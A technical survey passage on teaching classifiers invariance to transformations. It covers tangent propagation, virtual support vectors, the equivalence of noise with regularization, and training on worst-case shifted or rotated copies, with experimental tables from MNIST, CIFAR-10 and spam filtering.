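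The first experiment used an artificial problem with 30 random points in a square, where the correct boundary was a circle around the centre. Rotation about the centre never changes the correct answer, so each point had one tangent vector, at right angles to the line from the centre. Over 100 repetitions, the average test error was 6.25% for the plain machine and 3.87% with virtual examples. With the penalty, it fell steadily as γ approached 1, reaching 1.11% at best. The problem suits the penalty unusually well, because the invariance is exact and the penalty cannot be too strong.

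Chapelle and Schölkopf also ran a more realistic test on scanned postal digits from the USPS collection. They divided its 7,291 training digits into 23 sets of 317 and trained machines to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The penalty again beat virtual examples, though the plotted error rates all lie between 5.4% and 6.8%. Horizontal translation helped more than vertical, perhaps because the digits are already centred vertically. The comparison somewhat favoured the penalty, because each digit received only one shifted copy, to the right in one experiment and upwards in the other, whereas a squared penalty treats t and −t alike and so covers both directions.

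Their explanation for the advantage is that copies affect a support vector machine only near its boundary, while the penalty acts at every training example. If a digit lies far from the margin, its shifted copy probably does too, and neither influences the solution. One could object that the score doesn't have to be constant far from the boundary, where the answer is the same anyway, and the 1997 paper had already conceded this. Chapelle and Schölkopf reply that the distance from the boundary indicates how probable the class is, and a small shift should not change that probability much. This matters most to someone who uses the scores as well as the answers. But virtual support vectors had a practical advantage in 2001, as they had just set a record on the leading digit benchmark, while the nonlinear penalty still lacked a version for large training sets.

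### Directions learned from data

All these methods need someone to name the transformations, and there is no obvious list for news articles or land-survey data. In *The Manifold Tangent Classifier* (2011), Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues instead obtained tangent vectors from unlabelled data. They trained an autoencoder, a network that encodes an input as a list of features and then reconstructs the input from them. They also added a penalty for any response of the features to changes in the input. To reconstruct well despite this penalty, the encoder must still respond to the changes that distinguish an example from its close neighbours.

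A standard matrix decomposition of the encoder's Jacobian then gives the directions in which the encoder responds most strongly at x. Tangent Prop uses these directions as tangent vectors and makes the classifier insensitive to them. This assumes that examples of different classes lie on separate surfaces, so that the most common small variations stay within a class. On MNIST, the learned directions looked like small translations and rotations. For news articles, they corresponded to adding or removing similar words.

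Kumar, Sattigeri and Fletcher (2017), in *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs*, used a generative adversarial network, which consists of a generator that turns a short list of numbers into an image and a second network trained to tell the generator's images from real ones. (The name predates the current use of "adversarial training" for robustness, which is a different method.) They also trained an encoder to map images back to short lists, and took ten tangent vectors from its Jacobian. To save computation, they replaced the exact derivative with the squared difference between the outputs at x and x + v, with v drawn at random from the tangent vectors.

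The first three rows below come from Rifai and colleagues and the others from Kumar and colleagues.

| Task | Labelled examples | Error without tangents | Error with tangents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 13.47% | 12.03% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 4.77% | 3.64% |
| MNIST | Full training set | 1.04% | 0.81% |
| House numbers | 500 | 18.44% | 5.88% |
| House numbers | 1,000 | 8.11% | 5.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 21.83% | 20.23% |
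| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.63% | 16.96% |

On MNIST, the absolute gain shrinks as the number of labels grows, and with the full training set it is 23 fewer errors on 10,000 test digits. The largest gain was on house numbers with 500 labels, where the baseline varied by 4.8 points between runs. It also isn't clear how much the choice of directions contributed. With 1,000 labels, penalizing all directions equally reduced the error on house numbers to 4.74%, slightly lower than penalizing the tangent directions did, though the difference is within the variation between runs. Using both penalties gave the lowest average error in all four of Kumar and colleagues' settings.

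The quality of learned tangents depends on the model that supplies them. Kumar and colleagues attribute the weaker results on CIFAR-10 to an encoder that reconstructed the photographs poorly, sometimes as objects of another class. *Continuous Symmetry Discovery and Enforcement Using Infinitesimal Generators of Multi-parameter Group Actions* (2025) takes directions from the derivatives of a trained network. In its test case, the method recovered the known rotational symmetry of a function of two inputs.

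### Limits of a local penalty

A tangent vector is accurate only near x. In the stroke example, adding the tangent once to 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, exactly the stroke shifted by one pixel. Adding it twice gives 0, 0, −1, 1, 2, 0, which is not an image, while the true two-pixel shift is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The network's response is a separate source of error, because an output that is flat at x can still change steeply a short distance away. Simard and colleagues consider locality partly useful, because rotating a 6 far enough turns it into a 9.

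Some harmless changes, such as mirroring a photograph or replacing a letter in "Viagra" with a digit, have no tangent vector because they can't be made in ever smaller steps. Schölkopf and colleagues recommended virtual support vectors for mirror symmetry. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the best version of the method by Kumar and colleagues had an error of 16.20%, while a competing method that used mirrored copies had an error of 12.16%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that mirroring could explain the gap.

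The penalty also does not limit the network's response to changes at right angles to the tangent vectors. The faint speckle in the earlier example alters the stroke by 0.25, 0, 0, −0.25, 0, 0.25. Its dot product with the tangent vector 0, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 is zero, so the speckle has no component along the shift. With the invented slopes, it raises the output by 0.1 + 0.075 + 0.125 = 0.3. Even if training equalizes the slopes at the third and fifth pixels, so that the output no longer changes at the start of a shift, the speckle will still raise the output by 0.3, however large μ is.

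## Training on altered copies: virtual examples

To train on virtual examples, a program transforms a training example by a fixed or random amount and passes the result to the training algorithm with the original label. For neural networks, the program usually makes a new copy each time an image comes up in training, so the same version rarely recurs. The method requires no tangent vectors, so it can also handle abrupt changes such as mirroring, and it works with any learning algorithm.

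Besides choosing the transformations and their range, the designer has to decide how many copies to make and which examples to copy. These two decisions largely determine how much computation training takes.

### Virtual views

An early case for making examples from prior knowledge came from work on recognizing solid objects. Poggio and Vetter (1992), in *Recognition and Structure from One 2D Model View*, proved that a single view is enough to recognize a mirror-symmetric object, unless the view is special, such as exactly head-on. Vetter, Poggio and Bülthoff (1992), in *3D Object Recognition*, describe a view by the positions of labelled points on the object. To make a second, "virtual" view from the first, they swap the horizontal positions of each symmetric pair of points and reverse their signs.

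Suppose the outer corners of a person's eyes appear at 5 and −2, measured from the centre of the face. The swap moves them to 2 and −5, where they would appear if the face turned equally far the other way. In a head-on view, the corners might be at 3 and −3. The swap returns the same view, so the copy adds no information.

The proof assumes that every point is visible and there is no perspective. Under the same assumptions, an object without symmetry requires two views. People also seem to benefit from symmetry. In an experiment by Vetter and colleagues, participants who had seen one training view of a wire-like object were correct 77% of the time for symmetric objects and 64% for asymmetric ones. Guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy had a second peak near the angle of the virtual view.

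In *Incorporating prior information in machine learning by creating virtual examples*, Niyogi, Girosi and Poggio (1998) extended the idea to learning in general, with examples from object and speech recognition. They showed that in some contexts, adding virtual examples is mathematically equivalent to adding a penalty term (a regularizer) to the loss. They also warned that creating good virtual examples for real tasks is "highly nontrivial".

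### Virtual support vectors

A support vector machine needs copies of only some examples, the support vectors. Training keeps the machine's score at 1 or more for one class and at −1 or less for the other, though in practice it allows some violations and penalizes them. The support vectors are the examples that lie exactly at these limits or violate them. Removing all the other examples and training again would leave the boundary where it was.

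Suppose one 3 has a score of 2.5, and shifting it lowers the score by 0.5. The shifted copy has a score of 2, which still meets the requirement, so adding it to the training data changes nothing. If another 3 has a score of exactly 1, the same shift produces a copy with a score of 0.5. That violates the requirement, so training has to move the boundary or incur a penalty.

Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik (1996), in *Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines*, therefore proposed transforming only the support vectors:

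1. Train a support vector machine on the original examples.
2. Keep its support vectors and set the other examples aside.
3. Apply each chosen transformation to each support vector, and keep the label.
4. Train a second machine on the transformed examples.

For digits, this procedure runs ten times, once for each machine that separates one digit from the other nine.

Burges and Schölkopf (1996), in *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, tested the method on MNIST, with 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. They shifted each support vector by one pixel in each of four directions and left the machine's other settings unchanged. The test error fell from 1.4% to 1.0%, which is about 40 fewer mistakes. The gain varied by digit. The machine for 9 went from 56 errors to 40, while the machine for 4 made 30 both times.

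The first ten machines had an average of 1,952 support vectors each, so the second ten each trained on about 7,800 shifted digits. Shifting the whole training set would have produced 240,000. Total training time still doubled. Classification also took about twice as long, because a support vector machine compares each new digit with all its support vectors, and the second ten machines had an average of 4,444. Burges and Schölkopf then approximated each boundary with a much smaller set of artificial vectors. The resulting classifier used 22 times fewer operations than the original and had an error of 1.1%.

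The shortcut relies on the assumption that if an example is far from the boundary, its altered copies are too. This is plausible for one-pixel shifts, but a larger transformation could move a distant digit across the boundary, and the method would never generate that copy.

### Eight million digits

Later work used larger shifts and more copies. LeCun, *MNIST handwritten digit database*, lists virtual support vector machines by DeCoste and Schölkopf (2002) with errors of 0.68% for one-pixel shifts and 0.56% for two-pixel shifts, a difference of 12 test digits. The second result also involved straightening slanted digits, but this made no difference with one-pixel shifts, so the larger shifts probably account for the gain. These machines also used a different kernel from the 1996 ones, so the improvement from 1.0% did not come from the copies alone.

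The same table contains a cleaner comparison from 2007. A system that combined a trained feature extractor with support vector machines had an error of 0.83% when trained without altered copies. The error was 0.54% with copies made by affine transformations (shifts, rotations, stretches and slants) and 0.56% with copies made by elastic distortions, which bend an image irregularly.

Loosli, Canu and Bottou (2007), in *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines using Selective Sampling*, trained on 8.1 million deformed digits, or 135 for each MNIST training digit, using a single processor. Their program kept about 700 MB of digits, tangent vectors and random distortion patterns in memory and generated the deformed digits as needed, rather than storing them all, which would take more than 6 GB at one byte per pixel. The program used another 6.5 GB to store the results of comparisons between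 digits.

Selective sampling means using the current model to choose which examples to train on next. Loosli and colleagues built on an algorithm from *Fast Kernel Classifiers with Online and Active Learning* (Bordes, Ertekin and colleagues, 2005) that updates a support vector machine one example at a time. It reached competitive error rates after one pass through the data. Actively choosing the examples could make training faster and the resulting machine simpler and more accurate.

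Both ways of saving work make the training data depend on the model. With virtual support vectors, the first machine determines which digits get copies, but every chosen digit gets the same four shifts. Selective sampling repeats the choice throughout training and can pick one copy of a digit while passing over another. Neither method necessarily finds the most harmful copy, but both depart from a plain average over S(x). This makes them closer to adversarial training than Baird's generator, which distorted symbols without reference to any classifier.

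### What the copies add to the loss

*From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning* derives the connection between copies and penalties for the squared loss. Let s(α, x) be the copy of x transformed by a random amount α, and let Δ = f(s(α, x)) − f(x) be the resulting change in the output. The loss on the copy is

(y − f(x) − Δ)² = (y − f(x))² + Δ² − 2(y − f(x))Δ

The first term is the loss on the original, and the second is the output-matching penalty that Abu-Mostafa used for invariance hints. The third multiplies the model's error on the original by the change in its output. This equation is exact for transformations of any size.

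Now suppose that α is small, with mean zero and variance σ². Then Δ is approximately αf′ + ½α²f″, where f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to α at α = 0. The first derivative is the response to the tangent vector, the same rate that Tangent Prop penalizes. Over many copies, α averages to 0 and α² to σ², so the average loss is approximately

(y − f(x))² + σ²(f′)² − σ²(y − f(x))f″

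The stroke from the previous sections gives a numerical check of the formula. The output for "3" fell by 0.5 per pixel as the stroke moved right, and with the same invented slopes it rises by 0.5 per pixel as the stroke moves left. If the output is 0.8 and the target is 1, the original has a squared loss of 0.2² = 0.04. Quarter-pixel shifts to the right and left give outputs of 0.675 and 0.925, with losses of about 0.1056 and 0.0056. These losses average 0.0556, which is 0.0156 more than the original loss. The formula gives the same increase, σ²(f′)² = 0.0625 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0156. Its last term is zero because the output changes linearly with the shift.

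In general, the last term disappears only if the model is what Leen calls unbiased, meaning flexible enough to produce the average label for every input. When the same input can have different labels, this average is the output with the lowest squared loss, and the model's errors, y − f(x), then average to zero for each input. Adding slightly transformed copies moves the best output by an amount proportional to σ², so the last term shrinks to the order of σ⁴, which is negligible for small σ. The remaining terms are the Tangent Prop loss with the penalty weight μ equal to σ². With several independent transformations, each adds its own penalty, weighted by its own variance.

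In this result, the penalty weight is the variance of the distortions, which supports Simard and colleagues' objection that copies offer no separate control over the strength of the invariance. The approximation fails for large distortions. Leen did not address the objection that copies make learning slow. He proved that the two losses have the same minimum, to this level of approximation, but did not compare how quickly training reaches it.

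### Noise in every direction

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, covers the case in which the copies differ from the original by random noise. Leen's paper acknowledges that this work came first and treats it as a special case, in which the transformation adds a random vector to the input. If the noise is independent at each pixel with variance η², every pixel contributes a direction, and the penalty becomes

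η² Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

which is η² times the squared length of the output's gradient. Bishop suggested minimizing this penalty directly as an alternative to adding noise.

The squares of the six invented slopes for the stroke (0.4, 0.2, 0.4, −0.3, −0.1 and 0.5) add up to 0.71, so the noise penalty is 0.71η². Tangent Prop's penalty for a shift to the right disappears once the third and fifth slopes are equal. The noise penalty disappears only when all six are zero, and then the network no longer responds to small changes in the stroke. Training with noise therefore always conflicts with the requirement that the network respond to its input, but training with well-chosen transformations can avoid this conflict.

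Bishop repeated the derivation for the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use. For a yes-or-no output with probability p, the penalty divides each squared slope by p(1 − p). Networks usually compute p by passing a score through an S-shaped function whose slope is p(1 − p), so the penalty equals the score's squared slope multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. For the same slope, a noisy copy of a confidently classified example therefore adds about a twenty-fifth as much penalty as one at the boundary. Networks trained with this loss still give a small weight to copies far from the boundary, whereas support vector machines give them no weight.

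### How much data the copies replace

Leen and Bishop describe which function training on altered copies favours. Chen and colleagues calculate how much these copies improve a model's accuracy when it learns from a limited number of examples. When each training step uses a randomly transformed copy, training follows, on average, the gradient of the loss averaged over the orbit, the set of all transformed copies of an example. This averaging lowers the variance of the learned parameters.

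If the symmetry is exact and the training set is large, the size of this reduction depends on how much the gradient varies along the orbit. If the architecture already makes the network invariant, the gradient is the same everywhere on the orbit and the copies add nothing. So copies are most useful for symmetries that the architecture lacks. Convolutional networks, for example, are approximately invariant to shifts but not to rotations.

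Chen and colleagues worked out the gain from altered copies for a small two-layer network whose inputs are lists of d numbers. Shifting a list in a circle, so that the last number moves to the front, leaves the answer unchanged. In their simulations, training on all the shifted copies reduced the mean squared error of the parameters by a factor of about d/2. For d = 20, training on 1,000 examples and their shifted copies would match ordinary training on about 10,000 examples. This is a favourable case, because the symmetry is exact and the data come from a network of the same form.

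The theory concerns the full average over S(x), but training uses a limited sample of copies. *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples* (Balestriero, Misra and LeCun, 2022) measured how many copies are needed. Estimating the average squared loss accurately took between 1,000 and 10,000 randomly shifted copies of one artificial 64 × 64-pixel image. Copies of different images can partly substitute for one another, but even with thousands of MNIST images, a linear classifier needed at least 50 copies of each.

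For a linear classifier, they could also calculate the average exactly. The average squared loss over all copies equals the loss on the mean copy plus the variance of the output across copies. With random shifts, the mean copy is a blurred version of the original. Using formulas for the mean and variance, they could train as if on infinitely many copies without generating any. The results below are test accuracies on MNIST, with rotations of up to 5 degrees, shifts of up to about 5% of the image's width and scale changes of up to 2%.

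| Original digits | 1 copy each | 5 copies each | 10 copies each | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.7% | 12.5% | 45.8% | 55.8% |
| 1,000 | 50.4% | 72.6% | 75.1% | 76.2% |
| 10,000 | 78.5% | 80.5% | 80.9% | 80.9% |

With 10,000 digits, ten copies of each did as well as infinitely many, so the figure of 50 does not hold in every case. The very low accuracies in the first row probably have a separate cause, which is that 100 digits and five copies of each make 600 images, fewer than the 784 pixel weights the classifier has to learn for each digit class.

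Even training on infinitely many altered copies of 1,000 digits gave lower accuracy than training on 10,000 digits with one copy each. The copies vary in rotation, position and scale, but they don't include other people's ways of writing a 3.

Widening the transformations to rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to about 15% and scale changes of up to 10% reduced the best accuracy from 80.9% to 57.2%. A linear classifier is not nearly flexible enough here to satisfy Leen's assumption. It has one fixed weight per pixel for each digit, so it can ignore large shifts only by giving similar weights to pixels that are far apart, which removes much of the information that distinguishes the digits.

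Balestriero and colleagues also point to a possible side effect in image networks. When a photograph of a cat shifts slightly, the pixels along its outline change far more than those inside its body. Reducing the variance of the output therefore favours relying on the interior, which might help explain why some augmentations make networks rely more on texture and less on shape.

### Copies or built-in symmetry

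Building a symmetry into the architecture guarantees it for every input, while training on altered copies only encourages it. But Chen and colleagues found that in some linear models, training on altered copies gives estimates as accurate as those from a model restricted to invariant solutions.

The guarantee can also make a network slower. In Hebbar and colleagues' 2025 particle-physics comparison, PELICAN, which has built-in symmetry, was slow but no more accurate on ordinary test data, probably because 16 million training jets left little variance for the symmetry to remove.

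*Data Augmentation* (2026) showed that a small random sample of copies can be enough for accuracy but not for exact invariance in flexible models. Such a sample can also miss rare failures. If a classifier fails on one in a thousand copies of a digit, 50 random copies have only about a 5% chance of including a failure.

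## Training on the most harmful copy within a known set

Training can search S(x) for the copy with the highest loss and learn from that one, rather than relying on random sampling to find a rare failure. The set is still limited to changes the designer has chosen, such as small shifts and rotations, but training now lowers the maximum loss over the set instead of the average.

### The worst pair of copy and wrong label

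Teo and colleagues worked this out in 2007 for support vector machines and related classifiers. Their classifier gives each label y a score f(x, y) and picks the label with the highest score. In the form they used for their experiments, the loss on an example x with correct label y is

max over s and y′ of [ f(s(x), y′) − f(s(x), y) + Δ(y, y′) ]

Here s is any allowed transformation, y′ is any label, and Δ is 1 if y′ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The paper writes a supremum, which extends the maximum to infinite sets. For each copy, the bracket measures how close the highest-scoring wrong label comes to beating the right one, with a safety margin of 1. The scores below are invented, for a 3 and two altered copies.

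| Version | Score for "3" | Score for "5" | Score for "8" | Largest bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| One pixel to the right | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Turned by 10 degrees | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The loss is 1.2, which comes from the pair "turned by 10 degrees" and "5". The average of the last column is 0.5. If a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one on any copy, the difference in scores is at least 0 and Δ adds 1, so the loss is at least 1. A loss below 1 therefore guarantees the right answer on every copy in the set.

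For these classifiers, the training problem stays convex even with the maximum, so any local minimum is also a global one. Their scores are linear in the weights, so the bracket is linear too for a fixed copy and a fixed wrong label. The maximum of any number of linear functions is convex, so the result holds for any set of transformations. The argument doesn't apply to neural networks, whose scores are not linear in their weights.

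Because the set may be huge or infinite, training builds up a short list of copies as it goes:

1. Start with an empty list for every training example.
2. For each example, find the copy and wrong label with the largest bracket under the current classifier.
3. If that value exceeds the largest one already on the example's list by more than a tolerance ε, add the pair to the list and retrain on the listed pairs.
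4. Stop when a full pass over the examples adds nothing.

The number of steps grows at most in proportion to 1/ε. The designer has to supply a program that finds the worst copy.

### Older methods as special cases

The virtual support vector method resembles a single round of this loop, since it doesn't check whether the second machine fails on some other copy. Teo and colleagues remark that it is unclear which objective the older method optimizes. Their loop optimizes a definite objective and finds the necessary copies as it runs.

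Thore Graepel and Ralf Herbrich had treated transformations as polynomial curves. When a digit rotates, for example, each pixel value is approximately a polynomial in the angle. Requiring the right answer along the whole curve covers infinitely many copies at once, but it leads to a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that is usually hard to solve at large scale. The 2007 loss has the same form when S(x) is the curve, and the loop replaces the semidefinite program with repeated searches for the worst point.

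Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, described training as a game between two players. One chooses the classifier's weights, and the opponent sets up to K features of each input to zero, picking those whose removal hurts the classifier most. In a linear classifier, each feature contributes its value times its weight to the score for the correct class, so the opponent deletes the features with the K largest contributions. Their quadratic program needed a variable for every feature of every training example, which Teo and colleagues put at about 10 million variables for MNIST. The loop avoids this by adding only the most harmful deletions.

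Globerson and Roweis also showed digits after the most harmful deletion of 50 pixels, which made a 5 look as much as possible like a 3, and a 9 like a 7. A search for high loss can thus favour copies whose labels are no longer correct. Hounie and colleagues' method ran the same risk on house numbers. When training uses only the highest-loss copy of each example, that copy may be a mislabelled one, so the changes must preserve labels much more strictly than when copies are chosen at random.

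### Digits and spam

Teo and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with their twenty shifts, rotations, scalings and shears. They trained on only 10 to 50 samples of each digit, because knowledge of invariances matters most when data are scarce. Their worst-case machine and one trained on all the copies at once both made significantly fewer errors on the ordinary test digits than a machine trained without copies. The worst-case machine needed about half as many support vectors as the all-copies machine. They did not test the machines on the worst copy of each test digit.

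In the spam experiment, the opponent could rescale up to K word counts. Suppose "pills" contributes 2 to an email's spam score and "meeting" contributes −0.3, and the opponent may halve one count or multiply it by up to eight. Halving "pills" lowers the score by 1, while multiplying "meeting" by eight lowers it by 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, so the opponent's best change is to repeat "meeting". Sorting the words by their contributions is a quick way to find the best K changes, even in a large vocabulary.

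| Training | Changes allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | None | 74.8% |
| Worst deletion | Up to 14 words removed | 81.7% |
| Worst rescaling | Up to 10 counts multiplied by 0.5 to 8 | 83.7% |

These are again standard accuracies, so training against worst-case deletion improved accuracy on ordinary test emails by up to nine points, probably because it prevents the classifier from relying on a few words. Globerson and Roweis gave the example of "hurricane", which may identify spam in the training data but be missing from spam sent in a later month.

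The same four people later presented this work in "An Adversarial View of Covariate Shift", a chapter in *Dataset Shift* (2008), edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Training against an opponent who studies the current classifier was thus an established idea, already described as adversarial, five years before the first paper on adversarial examples in deep networks.

### Following the loss along the tangent vectors

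Deep networks need a different search, because their loss is not convex and their training sets are large. *Adaptive Data Augmentation for Image Classification* (Fawzi, Samulowitz and colleagues, 2016) introduced one. Its motivating example is a classifier that tells a vertical line from a horizontal one by comparing the ink at their usual positions. Moving the vertical line up or down hardly changes the classifier's score, but moving it sideways ruins the score. Copies shifted up or down would therefore add almost nothing to training, and a search for the highest loss would pick the sideways ones.

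The search covers the six parameters of an affine transformation. The loss changes with each parameter at a rate equal to the dot product of the input gradient and that parameter's tangent vector. Tangent Prop trains the network to make a similar product small, whereas this search uses the product to find a more damaging image. It moves each parameter by up to 0.05 in the direction that raises the loss, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats this five times.

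Fawzi and colleagues trained a network normally, then continued training with 30% of the images replaced by their worst-case versions. They used 5,000 MNIST digits and Small-NORB, which contains images of three-dimensional objects in five categories.

| Training | MNIST test error | Small-NORB test error |
|---|---|---|
| No copies | 1.84% | 6.80% |
| Random affine copies | 1.58% | 6.49% |
| Worst-case affine copies | 1.03% | 4.02% |

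The paper measured invariance by how far an image must move, turn or change size before the network changes its answer, and did not report accuracy on worst-case copies. On MNIST, the score was 1.62 after training without copies, 1.68 with random copies and 1.98 with worst-case copies. Random copies improved standard accuracy but barely improved this score.

### The worst of ten

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured worst-case accuracy directly in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width in each direction. Each transformation has only three parameters, so they could try a grid of 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations on every test image and count the image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

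Gradient search found harmful transformations less often than the grid did. On a CIFAR-10 network with a standard accuracy of 92.6%, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy to 62.7%, while picking the worst of ten random transformations reduced it to 20.1% and searching the full grid reduced it to 2.8%. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks and, on MNIST, large flat regions. A gradient search stops at a low peak and has no direction to follow in a flat region.

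Searching the full grid during training would be too slow, so they drew ten random transformations of each image and trained on the one with the highest loss. The expected loss of that one falls between the average and the maximum over the full set. In the earlier example of nine shifted versions of a 3, eight had a loss of 0.1 and one had a loss of 3. Ten random draws include the high-loss version with probability 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or about 69%, so the expected loss of the worst draw is about 2.1, compared with an average of 0.42 and a maximum of 3. Training took about six times as long as usual.

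| Images | Training | Unaltered | Random change | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | Random copies | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| MNIST | Worst of ten | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random copies | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
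| ImageNet | Random copies | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet | Worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

The CIFAR-10 network trained on random copies is as accurate on randomly changed images as on unchanged ones, but some allowed change causes an error on about four images in ten. Widening the random range to rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to 13% of the image width raised worst-case accuracy only to 61.7%, well below the 69.2% from training on the worst of ten copies in the narrower range.

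### Output matching and built-in symmetry

Training on the worst copy still compares the network's output on each copy only with the label. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on the original and the copy. They allowed nearly the same rotations and shifts and tested on the same grid of 775 transformations. They used the penalty with random copies and with worst-of-ten copies, so their results separate its effect from the effect of choosing the worst copy. The last row is for a network with built-in symmetry under quarter turns, mirroring and shifts. In each pair of columns, the first figure is standard accuracy and the second is accuracy on the worst of the 775 transformations.

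| Training | House numbers | Worst | CIFAR-10 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.5% | 18.9% | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| Random copies | 94.0% | 82.6% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Random copies, output matching | 96.2% | 90.9% | 89.5% | 73.2% |
| Worst of ten | 96.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Worst of ten, output matching | 96.1% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| Built-in symmetry, random copies | 95.1% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 71.6% |

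On CIFAR-10, training on the worst of ten copies instead of random copies raised worst-case accuracy by 12.9 points, while keeping random copies but adding output matching raised it by 14.9. Doing both raised it by 19.2, so the benefits overlap only partly. Output matching on random copies also takes much less computation, since it doesn't need ten trial copies per image. The comparison slightly favours output matching, because Yang and colleagues chose the strength of the matching penalty using worst-case accuracy on the test images.

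A gradient search that is too weak to test a network can still supply useful training examples. In their main comparison on CIFAR-10, the highest worst-case accuracy, 78.9%, came from a version that combined output matching with copies found by five gradient steps.

Among the networks trained with rotations, the one with built-in symmetry had the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the symmetry by itself did little for worst-case accuracy. Without random rotations in training, that network got only 16.9% of CIFAR-10 images right under the worst change. Symmetry under quarter turns does not cover a turn of 20 degrees. Similarly, *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) makes networks much more robust to shifts but finds no significant improvement for rotation or scaling. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*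 (2025) presents a network component that estimates how an image has been transformed. The component beat most alternatives, but all the models in that comparison trained on altered copies, an approach the paper describes as hard to outperform.

### How many examples worst-case training needs

A classifier that handles every copy of its training images may still fail on copies of new ones. Its error rate on those copies depends partly on how much freedom the opponent has in choosing them. Suppose a classifier misclassifies each of three digits under only one shift, and that shift is different for each digit. The opponent can cause an error of one third if it must apply the same shift to all three digits, but 100% if it can choose a shift for each digit.

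In *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024) analyse the weaker opponent, who chooses one transformation for the whole dataset. They measure the complexity of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that members of the family can label in every possible way. They show that a number of examples proportional to d/ε² is enough to come within ε of the family's best possible worst-case error, where d is the VC dimension of the classifiers combined with the transformations.

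Combining a network with a linear transformation of its input, such as a rotation or shift of an image, need not increase the VC dimension. If the network first multiplies its input by a matrix W, transforming the input by T beforehand has the same effect as replacing W with WT. When the first layer can be any matrix, the combined network already belongs to the original family.

Montasser and colleagues also show when minimizing the average error is enough. If some classifier in the family is right on every copy, ordinary training that reaches zero error on all copies also reduces the maximum error to zero. When no such classifier exists, the average error can be low even though the error on one transformation is high. For a finite set of transformations, they propose retraining repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the transformations that caused the most errors.

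The maximum has a weakness of its own, which they illustrate with error rates like these:

| Classifier | First transformation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| B | 49% | 49% | 49% |

Both have a worst-case error of 49%, so minimizing the maximum error does not favor A. One transformation that no classifier handles well can thus remove the incentive to reduce error on the others. A designer can instead subtract the lowest error that any classifier achieves on each transformation before taking the maximum. The largest difference is then 0 for A and 48 points for B, so this method favors A.

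The opponent who chooses separately for each example is harder to guard against, and the neural-network experiments above use this opponent. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) covers any choice of S(x), including norm balls. Earlier work showed that for some infinite sets, a classifier with no worst-case errors on the training data can still have a high worst-case error on new data, however many examples it trains on. For a set of k copies, a single classifier is enough, and the required number of examples grows only with the logarithm of k, so a grid of 775 rotations and shifts is a fairly mild case.

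Montasser proves that a majority vote works in the general case. The method draws random samples from the training data, trains a classifier on each to minimize worst-case error, and predicts the majority's answer. Each classifier may fail on some copy of a new image, but on average few fail on the same copy, so the majority is usually right. If the family contains a classifier with no worst-case errors, the vote's worst-case error shrinks in proportion to the VC dimension divided by the number of examples. The best previous guarantee required a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. However, the vote may need many classifiers, and Montasser proves that for some families no amount of data can make up for having too few.

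### Standard accuracy when every copy keeps its label

In the experiments by Engstrom and Yang and their colleagues, replacing random copies with the worst of ten raised worst-case accuracy every time. It also raised standard accuracy by 1.3 to 10.2 points, except on MNIST, where it made almost no difference. Compared with training without rotated copies, the effect of worst-of-ten training on standard accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 to a gain of about half a point on images of house numbers.

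Yang and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it need not cause any. They assume that the correct label, or the probability of each label if some images are ambiguous, is the same throughout S(x). The core of the argument is short. Let N(f) be the average loss of a classifier f on unaltered inputs and R(f) its average worst-case loss. Since S(x) includes x, N(f) can never exceed R(f). The best possible classifier for unaltered inputs can give the same output throughout S(x), because the label probabilities are the same there. For this classifier, call it f*, the worst case is no worse than the original, so R(f*) = N(f*). Any classifier g that minimizes the worst-case loss then satisfies

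N(g) ≤ R(g) ≤ R(f*) = N(f*)

so g is also as good as possible on unaltered inputs.

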